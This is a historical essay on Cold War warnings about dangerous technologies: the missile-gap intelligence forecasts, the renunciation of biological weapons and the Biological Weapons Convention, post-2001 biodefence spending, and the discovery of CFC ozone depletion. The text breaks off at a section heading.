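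Stalin was thinking in national terms too, so Sears's theory can cover both governments. But that makes it hard to test, because any refusal then counts as evidence of national framing. The theory would be more informative if Stalin had once been open to international control and American conduct had changed his mind. If that happened, he was most likely open to it before Hiroshima, when the Soviet programme was still small and Bohr and Franck wanted to approach the Soviets. Nobody tried, so the possibility can't be ruled out. But Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, and *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* concludes that he seems never to have considered international control, while Truman was "only half persuaded".

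The two framings also overlapped more than the theory suggests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that national security thinking obscured the case for protecting humanity, but concedes that the two often intertwine. In the Franck Report, Franck and his colleagues wanted international control for everyone's sake, but argued for it partly on grounds of American national security. They warned that the United States would be especially vulnerable in an atomic war because its people and industry were crowded into a few large cities.

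## The missile gap, 1957–1961

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying over Moscow's annual air show. The Bison was new and looked able to reach the United States. US Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had shown, and used the size of the Bison factory to estimate future production. By 1956 American intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

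*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), the CIA's volume of histories and documents on the period, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how CIA economists undermined that bomber forecast. The economists, assigned only to estimate Soviet military spending, looked at photographs of Bisons leaving the factory. They found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation required batches of ten.

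The Air Force replied that the sample was small, and that a figure of ten fitted everything else it believed about the factory and Soviet aims. It also had money at stake, because a large Soviet bomber force was the best argument for a large American one. The air show may have been a trick too. In the JFK Library's 2011 panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali says the Soviets flew the same bombers round in a loop, although Kaplan had written in 1983 that nobody had confirmed this.

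The two sides were still arguing in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The forecasters then dropped their bomber forecast, but they still believed that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's, so they concluded that it had decided to build missiles instead. According to Kaplan, they forecast 500 missiles, the same number they had forecast for bombers.

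### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On October 4 a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, a metal sphere with a radio transmitter, into orbit. The launch demonstrated a real capability, and it was unusually easy to check because amateurs around the world could pick up the signal. Nobody had a defence against an ICBM in flight.

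Americans could not tell from Sputnik how many missiles the Soviets had or how quickly they could fire one. The rocket that launched it, which Americans called the SS-6, was excellent for spaceflight but clumsy as a weapon, because it needed an enormous launch site and burned a supercooled propellant that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. American analysts took almost four years to learn how much these drawbacks mattered.

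On November 7, 1957, the Security Resources Panel, a group of outside experts, gave President Dwight Eisenhower *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the study began with a question about fallout shelters and involved more than ninety people. They soon widened the study to ask whether American nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack.

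Strategic Air Command, which flew the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers, kept its planes at a limited number of unprotected bases. The panel thought a Soviet missile attack in 1959 or 1960 might destroy so many on the ground that the United States could not properly retaliate, according to a National Security Council record archived by the rights group ICAAD. The panel recommended putting bombers on faster alert, improving radar, and building more missiles, bombers and submarines. In its report, quoted by the Army War College's War Room, the panel wrote that existing plans for civilians would "afford no significant protection". It therefore wanted a national programme of fallout shelters, which the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* puts at $22.5 billion. The country was then spending about $40 billion a year on its whole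 military.

Eisenhower kept the report secret and did not act on most of it. Within weeks, Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post described it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Democrats in Congress demanded the full text and did not get it. The New York Times (1973) reported its release more than fifteen years later, after an appeal to a review committee whose chairman was Eisenhower's son. Until then, the public knew of the report's warnings from the leak but could not examine the evidence behind them.

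### Forecasts and missiles

The agencies recorded their joint view of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers to which any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The table compares their forecasts with the findings of later analysis. From 1960 on, the figures count missiles on launchers, ready to fire, rather than every missile built.

The figures for February 1960 come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. Those for August 1960 come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Those for September 1961 come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The other figures, including the later count, are in Bird and Bird. A dash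 means there was no separate figure.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | End of 1962 | 500 | – | – | 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | – | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | – | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
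| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | – | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | – | 91 |

In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on any figure, so the main forecast in those rows is from CIA director Allen Dulles. The paper had 36 dissenting footnotes.

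The Army and Navy came closest to the true number of Soviet missiles, but few colleagues took them seriously. The CIA and the Air Force suspected them of guessing low because a small Soviet threat would leave more of the budget for ships and soldiers. Naval intelligence also had a poor record, since its chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The suspicion may well have been fair, even though the low estimates were more accurate, because the Army and Navy stood to gain from a low number, as the Air Force did from a high one.

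The agencies estimated shorter-range missiles much more accurately. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet force aimed mainly at Western Europe had 250 to 300 launchers, and they had photographs of many of the sites. The Soviet Union was building missiles in large numbers, but most of them couldn't reach the United States.

### How the forecasters went wrong

The estimate of 500 bombers was based partly on American targeting studies, which suggested that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy American nuclear forces and cities. Analysts assumed this was what Moscow wanted, and they kept that assumption when they applied the number to missiles. They knew the Soviets could build 500 missiles, because Soviet industry was large and a factory's floor space gives some idea of its output, but they had almost no evidence that the Soviets were doing so.

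Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the missile gap came from a lopsided comparison. People compared the number of missiles the US government planned to have with the number Moscow could have if it tried. The United States could also have built many more than it planned, so using the same method for both countries would have shown a much smaller gap, or none.

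In January 1960 the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies would now forecast what the Soviets would probably do. This was a better method, but it looked like a trick because the numbers fell just as an election year began. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened a hearing that month by saying that senators would ask Dulles why "the yardstick" had changed.

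Analysts using the new method still had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. In February most of the agencies judged that the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they saw one coming. The Air Force's intelligence chief believed they were after "decisive military superiority" and would pay whatever it cost. Anyone who started from his view had to expect hundreds of missiles and, if photographs didn't show them, conclude that the cameras had missed them.

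The U-2's cameras had missed a great deal. The spy plane flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, but it made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months because of Soviet protests. Gene Poteat, a former CIA engineer on the JFK Library panel, recalled that the agency had no case officers in the country. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan.

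Other signs pointed to a small force. In August 1959 a panel of missile engineers advising the CIA found that the Soviets had tested 25 ICBMs, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Army's intelligence chief rightly objected, in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, that his colleagues were throwing out "negative indications" as insufficient evidence and that this led to unrealistic overestimates.

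His colleagues had reason to be cautious, because finding no missiles in the areas they had photographed proved little about the rest of the country. SAC's intelligence staff went much further and gave briefings, with photographs, on the barns and medieval monasteries where the Soviets might be hiding ICBMs. Photographs could not have refuted this idea, since anyone who believed it could take an empty site as a sign of better hiding.

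Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears of a missile gap by exaggerating Soviet production. He said his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun. CIA analysts accepted the announcement as fact in two papers that year. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

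In about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile that was easier to handle. Naftali says Khrushchev also wanted to spend more on consumers, and chose to stay behind for a few years while pretending to be ahead. American analysts took the continuing SS-6 tests for preparations to deploy the missile, but much of the testing served the space programme.

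### Senators, columnists and a missile company

Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri and former secretary of the Air Force, wanted to be president. In 1958 his former assistant Thomas Lanphier told him that the CIA was hiding the true number of Soviet missile tests. Lanphier by then worked for the president of Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM, and would have received a larger order if the Soviet programme were bigger.

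Symington took Lanphier to see Dulles that August. Dulles said the Soviets had test-fired six ICBMs. Lanphier insisted the number was much higher, so Dulles had an Air Force colonel look into it. The colonel found nothing to support Lanphier's claim, and the investigators suspected that Lanphier's friends in Air Force intelligence had been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

Lanphier made one good point. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had run only six could not be about to deploy a hundred. He argued that either the count of tests or the forecast had to be wrong, and he believed it was the count. Over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted that the forecast was wrong, though they had no better one to replace it. On August 29 Symington took Eisenhower a letter in which he told the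 president that his intelligence agencies were misleading him.

Two weeks earlier, on August 14, Senator John F. Kennedy of Massachusetts had told the Senate that the nation could afford to "close the missile gap". The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives this as the first use of the phrase. Robert McNamara, later Kennedy's secretary of defense, said Kennedy had gotten the Air Force's figures from Symington.

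Joseph Alsop, a widely read newspaper columnist, published the most frightening estimates of the gap. In October 1959 he wrote that, according to secret intelligence, the Soviet Union would have up to 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Four months later, the highest figure in the official estimate, from an Air Force dissent, was 800 for 1963, including missiles in storage. Naftali says that the Air Force was leaking its figures to journalists and that Alsop used them to lead the debate.

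The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, produced a more careful version of the alarm. In January 1959 its analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that the important measure was how much of the American force would survive a first strike, not the number of missiles. The argument was good, and SAC's bases were exposed. But the urgency of the problem still depended on how many missiles the Soviets had, and after 1958 RAND received its estimates only from the Air Force. Its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, which they thought was generous, but they did not know that the Army and Navy expected 50.

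Eisenhower was sure that the critics were wrong. When talk of a missile gap began, he had an aide find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical. But Congress did not know that the U-2 existed, and he would not reveal it to win an argument. Chaim Kaufmann's study of the Iraq war describes an administration that published the findings that helped its case and hid the rest, while Eisenhower's hid evidence in 1960 that would have helped it.

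The secrecy most hindered people who wanted to check the claim honestly. A senator could compare a leaked Air Force figure with the president's assurance that all was well, but he could not see the photographs or the footnotes in which the Army and Navy disagreed. History News Network (2004) reports that 47 percent of Americans in 1960 believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles and rockets.

### What Kennedy knew

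Kennedy won the Democratic nomination in July 1960 and kept making the charge until the election. In October he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead "in those very decisive weapons of war in the early 1960s". Historians still disagree about whether he believed it.

Martin Walker, quoted by History News Network, says there was no gap "and Kennedy knew it". The best evidence for this is a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower, described in Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Dulles wrote that he had briefed Kennedy for over two hours on July 23, on subjects including Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Day takes this to disprove the story that Kennedy remained uninformed until he became president. He adds that the matter isn't settled, because nobody then had proof that the unphotographed parts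 of Siberia were empty of missiles.

The estimates count against Walker. A week after the briefing, Dulles signed a paper forecasting 150 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. When the alarm began, the United States had scheduled 65 Atlas missiles for 1961. If Dulles told Kennedy what he believed, he said there would probably be a gap, though a smaller one than the Air Force feared. Eisenhower also arranged for SAC to brief Kennedy, and SAC's officers thought even the Air Force's figures were too low.

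On the JFK Library panel, Kaplan makes the more modest charge that the candidates knew very little and in a way did not want to know more. This fits the evidence better. Kennedy went on speaking as though the experts agreed even after the director of the CIA told him they did not. Around the time he took office, a scientific adviser told him the gap was a fiction. He reportedly swore, more in anger than in relief, and if that is true, he had not known before.

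Kennedy's next statement about the gap is harder to defend. In February 1961 McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. Kennedy then said at a news conference that it would be "premature to reach a judgment". Reeves calls this a lie in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. The statement was convenient, because Kennedy was about to ask Congress for more money. But he could have defended it as literally true, since the agencies were still reviewing the evidence and in June published another estimate that was far too high.

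On a later secret White House recording, McNamara blames the myth of the missile gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy gets a laugh by counting himself among those who spread it, as "a patriotic and misguided man".

### Photographs from orbit

The answer came from Corona, a satellite project that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958. The satellite photographed the ground and dropped the film back to earth in a capsule. Thirteen attempts failed or fell short. The fourteenth, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were blurry at first, but within a year analysts could recognize launch sites in the field, partly because they resembled the ones at the test range.

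In spring 1961, Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy of Soviet military intelligence told his British and American contacts that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. The CIA did not rely on him alone, since he might have been a plant, but his report made it easier to believe that the pictures showed no missiles because there were none to photograph.

On September 21, 1961, the agencies issued a new estimate that put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. They now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies expected 75 to 125 launchers by the middle of 1963, and the later count was 91. Better evidence had allowed the same analysts, studying the same opponent, to go from a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 35 or more to one that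 was right. Four days after the estimate, Alsop, who had done so much to spread the claim of a missile gap, reported in his column that the maximum had fallen below 50.

Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and the Kennedy administration wanted him to know that his bluff had failed. On October 21 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States was well ahead. He said that even after a surprise attack, it could hit back with at least as much as the Soviets could use in a first strike.

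Naftali thinks this public humiliation was dangerous. In his account, Khrushchev had built his whole security policy on the bluff, and when it failed he decided to pressure the United States everywhere, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedys had a secret channel to Moscow. Naftali says he doesn't know whether a private message would have worked better. Khrushchev had other reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, so the speech was at most one cause among several.

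### Why the missiles kept coming

The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959, before the Soviet Union deployed any, and it was never behind. The build-up continued anyway. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, found that within months of taking office Kennedy won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15 percent. He argues that the administration perpetuated the myth of a missile gap to justify the increases.

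Its largest product was the Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could launch from an underground silo within minutes. Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that SAC wanted 10,000 Minutemen, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000, and the White House thought 600 would do, and that McNamara settled on 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, McNamara said it was the lowest number he could get the chiefs to accept.

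Kennedy also asked why the country needed so many missiles now that the Soviets had so few. By Naftali's account, the answer was largely political. If Moscow began a big programme immediately, the United States might be behind in four years, and nobody wanted to be blamed for that. The reason to build had been a large Soviet force, but now the possibility of one was enough. The Soviets eventually built a very large force. Kaplan mentions the view that the American build-up provoked it, and the opposite view that they would have built it anyway.

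The Gaither panel, which had given the warning, had asked for both a force that could survive an attack and shelters for civilians. Minuteman silos and the Navy's new missile submarines did much to meet the first request, but neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy built shelters on anything like the scale the panel proposed. Shelters had no lobby comparable to the Air Force, contractors and members of Congress who backed missiles.

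The Air Force accepted the panel's advice just as selectively. It agreed to keep some bombers in the air at all times, which wore them out and so brought replacements sooner. It successfully resisted hardened underground shelters for them, arguing that these would cost $10 billion or more and might not work. Kaplan thinks it really objected because shelters might have led the government to cut back on airborne patrols and on spreading out bases, both of which helped the Air Force's budget. If he is right, this is an instance of capture, because the Air Force used the panel's warning to support measures that brought it money and rejected one meant to protect the same bombers.

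Others gained too. The Democrats had an issue on which Eisenhower, a former general, looked weak. Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, a margin so small that the missile gap, like almost any other issue, could have decided the election. The CIA, which had no authority to analyse foreign militaries at the start of the 1950s, ended up with a much larger role. Khrushchev gained a few years of undeserved respect, but the United States responded by building a far bigger force than his.

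### The case for assuming the worst

Kennedy summed up the case for acting on the warnings when he said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country "to err on the side of security". The Soviet Union was secretive and hostile, and it had beaten the United States to a frightening technology. Overestimating the Soviet missile force would waste money, but underestimating it could leave the United States unable to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation was the main thing that kept the peace. Naftali asks how any president could safely have announced that Khrushchev was bluffing when the intelligence agencies could not give him a firm number of Soviet missiles.

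This defence is persuasive for 1957 and 1958. Nobody outside the Soviet government could have known about the decision to skip the SS-6, and estimates made without that knowledge were not inflated just because they turned out to be wrong. The defence also fits some of the measures better than others. Spreading bombers over more bases, putting missiles in submarines and spending heavily on satellites to find out how many ICBMs the Soviets had all made sense whether the number was ten or five hundred.

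This defence works less well for the politics of 1960. By then there had still been few tests, the search for sites had failed, and two of the armed services were telling the others that the forecast was much too high. Caution could still justify preparing for the worst, but it could not justify telling the public, as Symington, Alsop and Kennedy did, that the worst would happen. The defence fails for the later Minuteman orders, because after September 1961 the government knew roughly how many missiles it faced and could expect to see new sites while they were being built.

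Overestimating Soviet missiles also did harm beyond the expense. The United States wanted better intelligence, so it sent Francis Gary Powers over the Soviet Union in a U-2 on May 1, 1960, to photograph suspected launch sites. The Soviets shot him down, which ended the flights and left analysts with even less evidence. An opponent can also respond to a build-up meant only as insurance. Johnson, by then president, told a private gathering in 1967 that satellites had shown the guesses to be "way off" and that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

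By the mid-1970s some critics believed that the CIA had overcorrected for the missile gap. In 1974 Wohlstetter accused it of underestimating Soviet missile deployments year after year, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, write a rival assessment from the same secret evidence. The complaint had some basis, since a later official review found that the estimates of the 1970s had been too slow to reflect how accurate Soviet missiles were becoming. But Team B, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assumed from the start that Moscow was seeking superiority, much as the Air Force had assumed in 1960, and several of its claims about particular weapons proved badly exaggerated. When it found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to detect American submarines without using sound, it suggested that they might already have deployed one in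 secret.

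## Warnings that led to restraint: biological weapons and the ozone layer

The United States built the atomic bomb, and later a thousand Minuteman missiles, after warnings about weapons its enemies might have. Two warnings during the Cold War led governments to show restraint instead. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which spread disease or natural poisons, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

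### The case against a cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the US government's new arms control agency. He visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the army developed biological weapons, and asked a colonel why it was making anthrax spores. The colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls deciding that this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had a great deal to lose from a cheap alternative.

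The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) reported Meselson's further argument that biological weapons were still expensive but would become cheap once somebody had finished the pioneering work, and then "an insane man could wipe out New York City." Nathan Sears counted these weapons among the cases in which the great powers accepted that something threatened humanity as a whole. But Meselson's argument to officials was mostly about American advantage, so here a national security argument favoured restraint.

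In February 1967 scientists delivered a petition to President Lyndon Johnson. The press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), reported more than 5,000 signers, including 17 Nobel laureates. They asked for a White House study, a promise never to start using gas or biological weapons, and an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam.

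Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, requested the study in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, knew Meselson from Harvard and took papers from him on the subject. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later said it had made a big impression.

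In October the National Security Council staff summarized the findings in a secret paper. They thought biological weapons were unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in a nuclear war. They also thought the weapons were a poor way to answer a biological attack, because detecting the attack and then infecting anyone in return would take so long. Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to limiting the programme to defence.

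Nixon announced his decision on November 25, 1969. The order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced every method of biological warfare and confined the programme to defensive research, though it allowed scientists to study offensive uses when they needed to know what to defend against. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

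The scientists got more than they had asked for on biological weapons but less on chemical ones. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. He also gained politically, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved as much. Giving up biological weapons was a large concession, but most of the government did not want them.

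Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, doubts the official explanation. In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls Nixon's public claims that the weapons were unpredictable and could cause global epidemics "demonstrably false". Tests over the Pacific in 1964 had shown that the weapons could threaten whole cities, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Tucker finds it plausible that the administration wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were not worth having.

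If so, officials understated what the weapons could do in order to encourage restraint. But the October paper, which was secret, also described the weapons as having little military value, so that assessment cannot have been meant only for foreigners. A weapon can work well in trials and still add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving chemical weapons for later. Its draft banned research and provided for inspections. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

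The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect three years later. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), quotes the members' promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Members may keep types and quantities they can justify for peaceful or protective uses. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, they had nine months to destroy everything else or convert it to peaceful uses. The convention now has 189 member states but no inspectors. Inspectors would also have trouble telling peaceful work from weapons work, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report had found with atomic plants, because the same anthrax culture could serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons factory.

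The Soviet Union signed the convention and violated it from the day it took effect. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

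To explain why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons, Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to geopolitical fears, the way the Soviet military acquired weapons, and ambitious scientists. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and leading biologists learned to "play the military card" to get money for genetic engineering. American missile builders had also cited a gap with the Soviet Union when asking for funds. The evidence is thin because the documents from the time remain secret and the managers who later talked were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a 900-page history of the programme and still could not say definitively why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

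American conduct may have increased Soviet suspicion. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks news of the stock probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, but it became public only in 1975, so it can at most have reinforced a decision already made.

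In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. If one of the ban's best-informed supporters could be misled for so long, other outsiders had little chance of checking Soviet compliance.

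The United States and Britain learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme when the director of one of its laboratories defected in 1989. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme, but he denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, his successor, admitted in 1992 that it did, but talks on access to the Russian military laboratories collapsed in 1996.

In his history of the American programme, Ed Regis called Nixon's decision one of the great failures of recent political history because the Soviets went on building biological weapons. Tucker, reviewing the book, called that excessively harsh and argued that many more states would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can test this, but the United States gave up little either way, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

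The October paper is good evidence that low military value and the existence of nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States to stop. Neither was enough on its own, because the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and made the opposite choice. It is harder to establish whether moral disgust stopped other countries. Tucker believes it was important, but reluctance to use a weapon leaves few records. The American decision was probably also easier because no large company depended on selling biological weapons, though this is a guess made in hindsight.

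Business interests became an obstacle to inspections. In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. Meselson says the American drug industry's association opposed factory visits without asking its members, and that the head of Merck later told him the company would have welcomed them. In July 2001 the Bush administration said the protocol could not verify compliance and might expose biodefence work and business secrets, and rejected it.

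A new working group on strengthening the convention must report to a review conference in 2027. At the group's August 2026 session, its chairman cited AI-designed viruses as a reason to hurry, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that five negotiating days remained after August. The group has scheduled them for December 7 to 11.

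### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organizations, and five people died. Congress responded by raising federal spending on civilian biodefence from roughly half a billion dollars in fiscal year 2001 to more than $7 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure was a peak and included funds for buying vaccines and drugs over several years. Spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health grew from about $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion in 2003.

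In October 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of US laboratories at the highest level of biological containment had grown from five before the attacks to fifteen, counting those under construction or planned. No federal agency was responsible for tracking the number of laboratories at the next level down. The office reasoned that every such laboratory carries some risk of an accident or theft, so adding laboratories raises the total risk.

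The source of the letters made that argument more pressing. Wampler noted that by December 2001 federal scientists had found the powder almost indistinguishable in important respects from the old American programme's anthrax. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, had sent the letters. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the genetic evidence fitted the FBI's account but could not prove it. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside biodefence. The government responded to the attack by giving many more people access to dangerous germs.

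Supporters of the build-up answered that the country had been short of safe laboratories and treatments regardless of who had sent the letters, and that the research would also help against natural epidemics. Part of this proved correct, since a federal agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop medical defences later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines. But this is a better argument for the vaccine programme than for the number of laboratories, which grew without any national assessment of how many the country needed.

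Researchers who worked on other germs also complained. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter in *Science* to the head of the National Institutes of Health. They said grants for six bacteria that few Americans ever caught had risen about fifteenfold, while grants for more common diseases had fallen. The signers had their own funding at stake, as did the universities, government laboratories and vaccine makers that gained from the spending. Some of that spending was classified, and outsiders could not easily judge what it was for.

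### Spray cans and the upper atmosphere

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were nearly ideal industrial chemicals because they didn't burn, weren't poisonous in ordinary use and reacted with almost nothing. Companies used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and push deodorant out of spray cans. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked in *Nature* what happened to CFCs after they were used.

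CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom in a second reaction and can react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. In September 1974 Molina and Rowland publicly called for an end to CFC releases.

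DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. The industry replied that the theory was unproven, paid for research and argued that governments should wait for measurements of ozone loss. DuPont also promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health through ozone loss. Wanting measurements was reasonable, but CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so waiting until the damage was clear meant accepting much more of it.

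The first cuts in CFC use came in spray cans. American consumers began buying fewer of them, and in 1975 the wax and polish maker S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs. The federal government banned most aerosol uses from 1978. Companies could easily switch to pumps or to hydrocarbon propellants, which were often cheaper, but CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and electronics. DuPont had been looking for substitutes, but it dropped most of that work around 1980 because the substitutes would cost more and there was little sign of further regulation.

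The National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from more than 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical.

Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that, by their ground measurements, springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. NASA's satellite data confirmed the loss over an area as large as the continent. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine would destroy ozone, but they had expected severe damage to take longer to appear. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, where reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds greatly speed up the destruction.

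### Why DuPont changed its position

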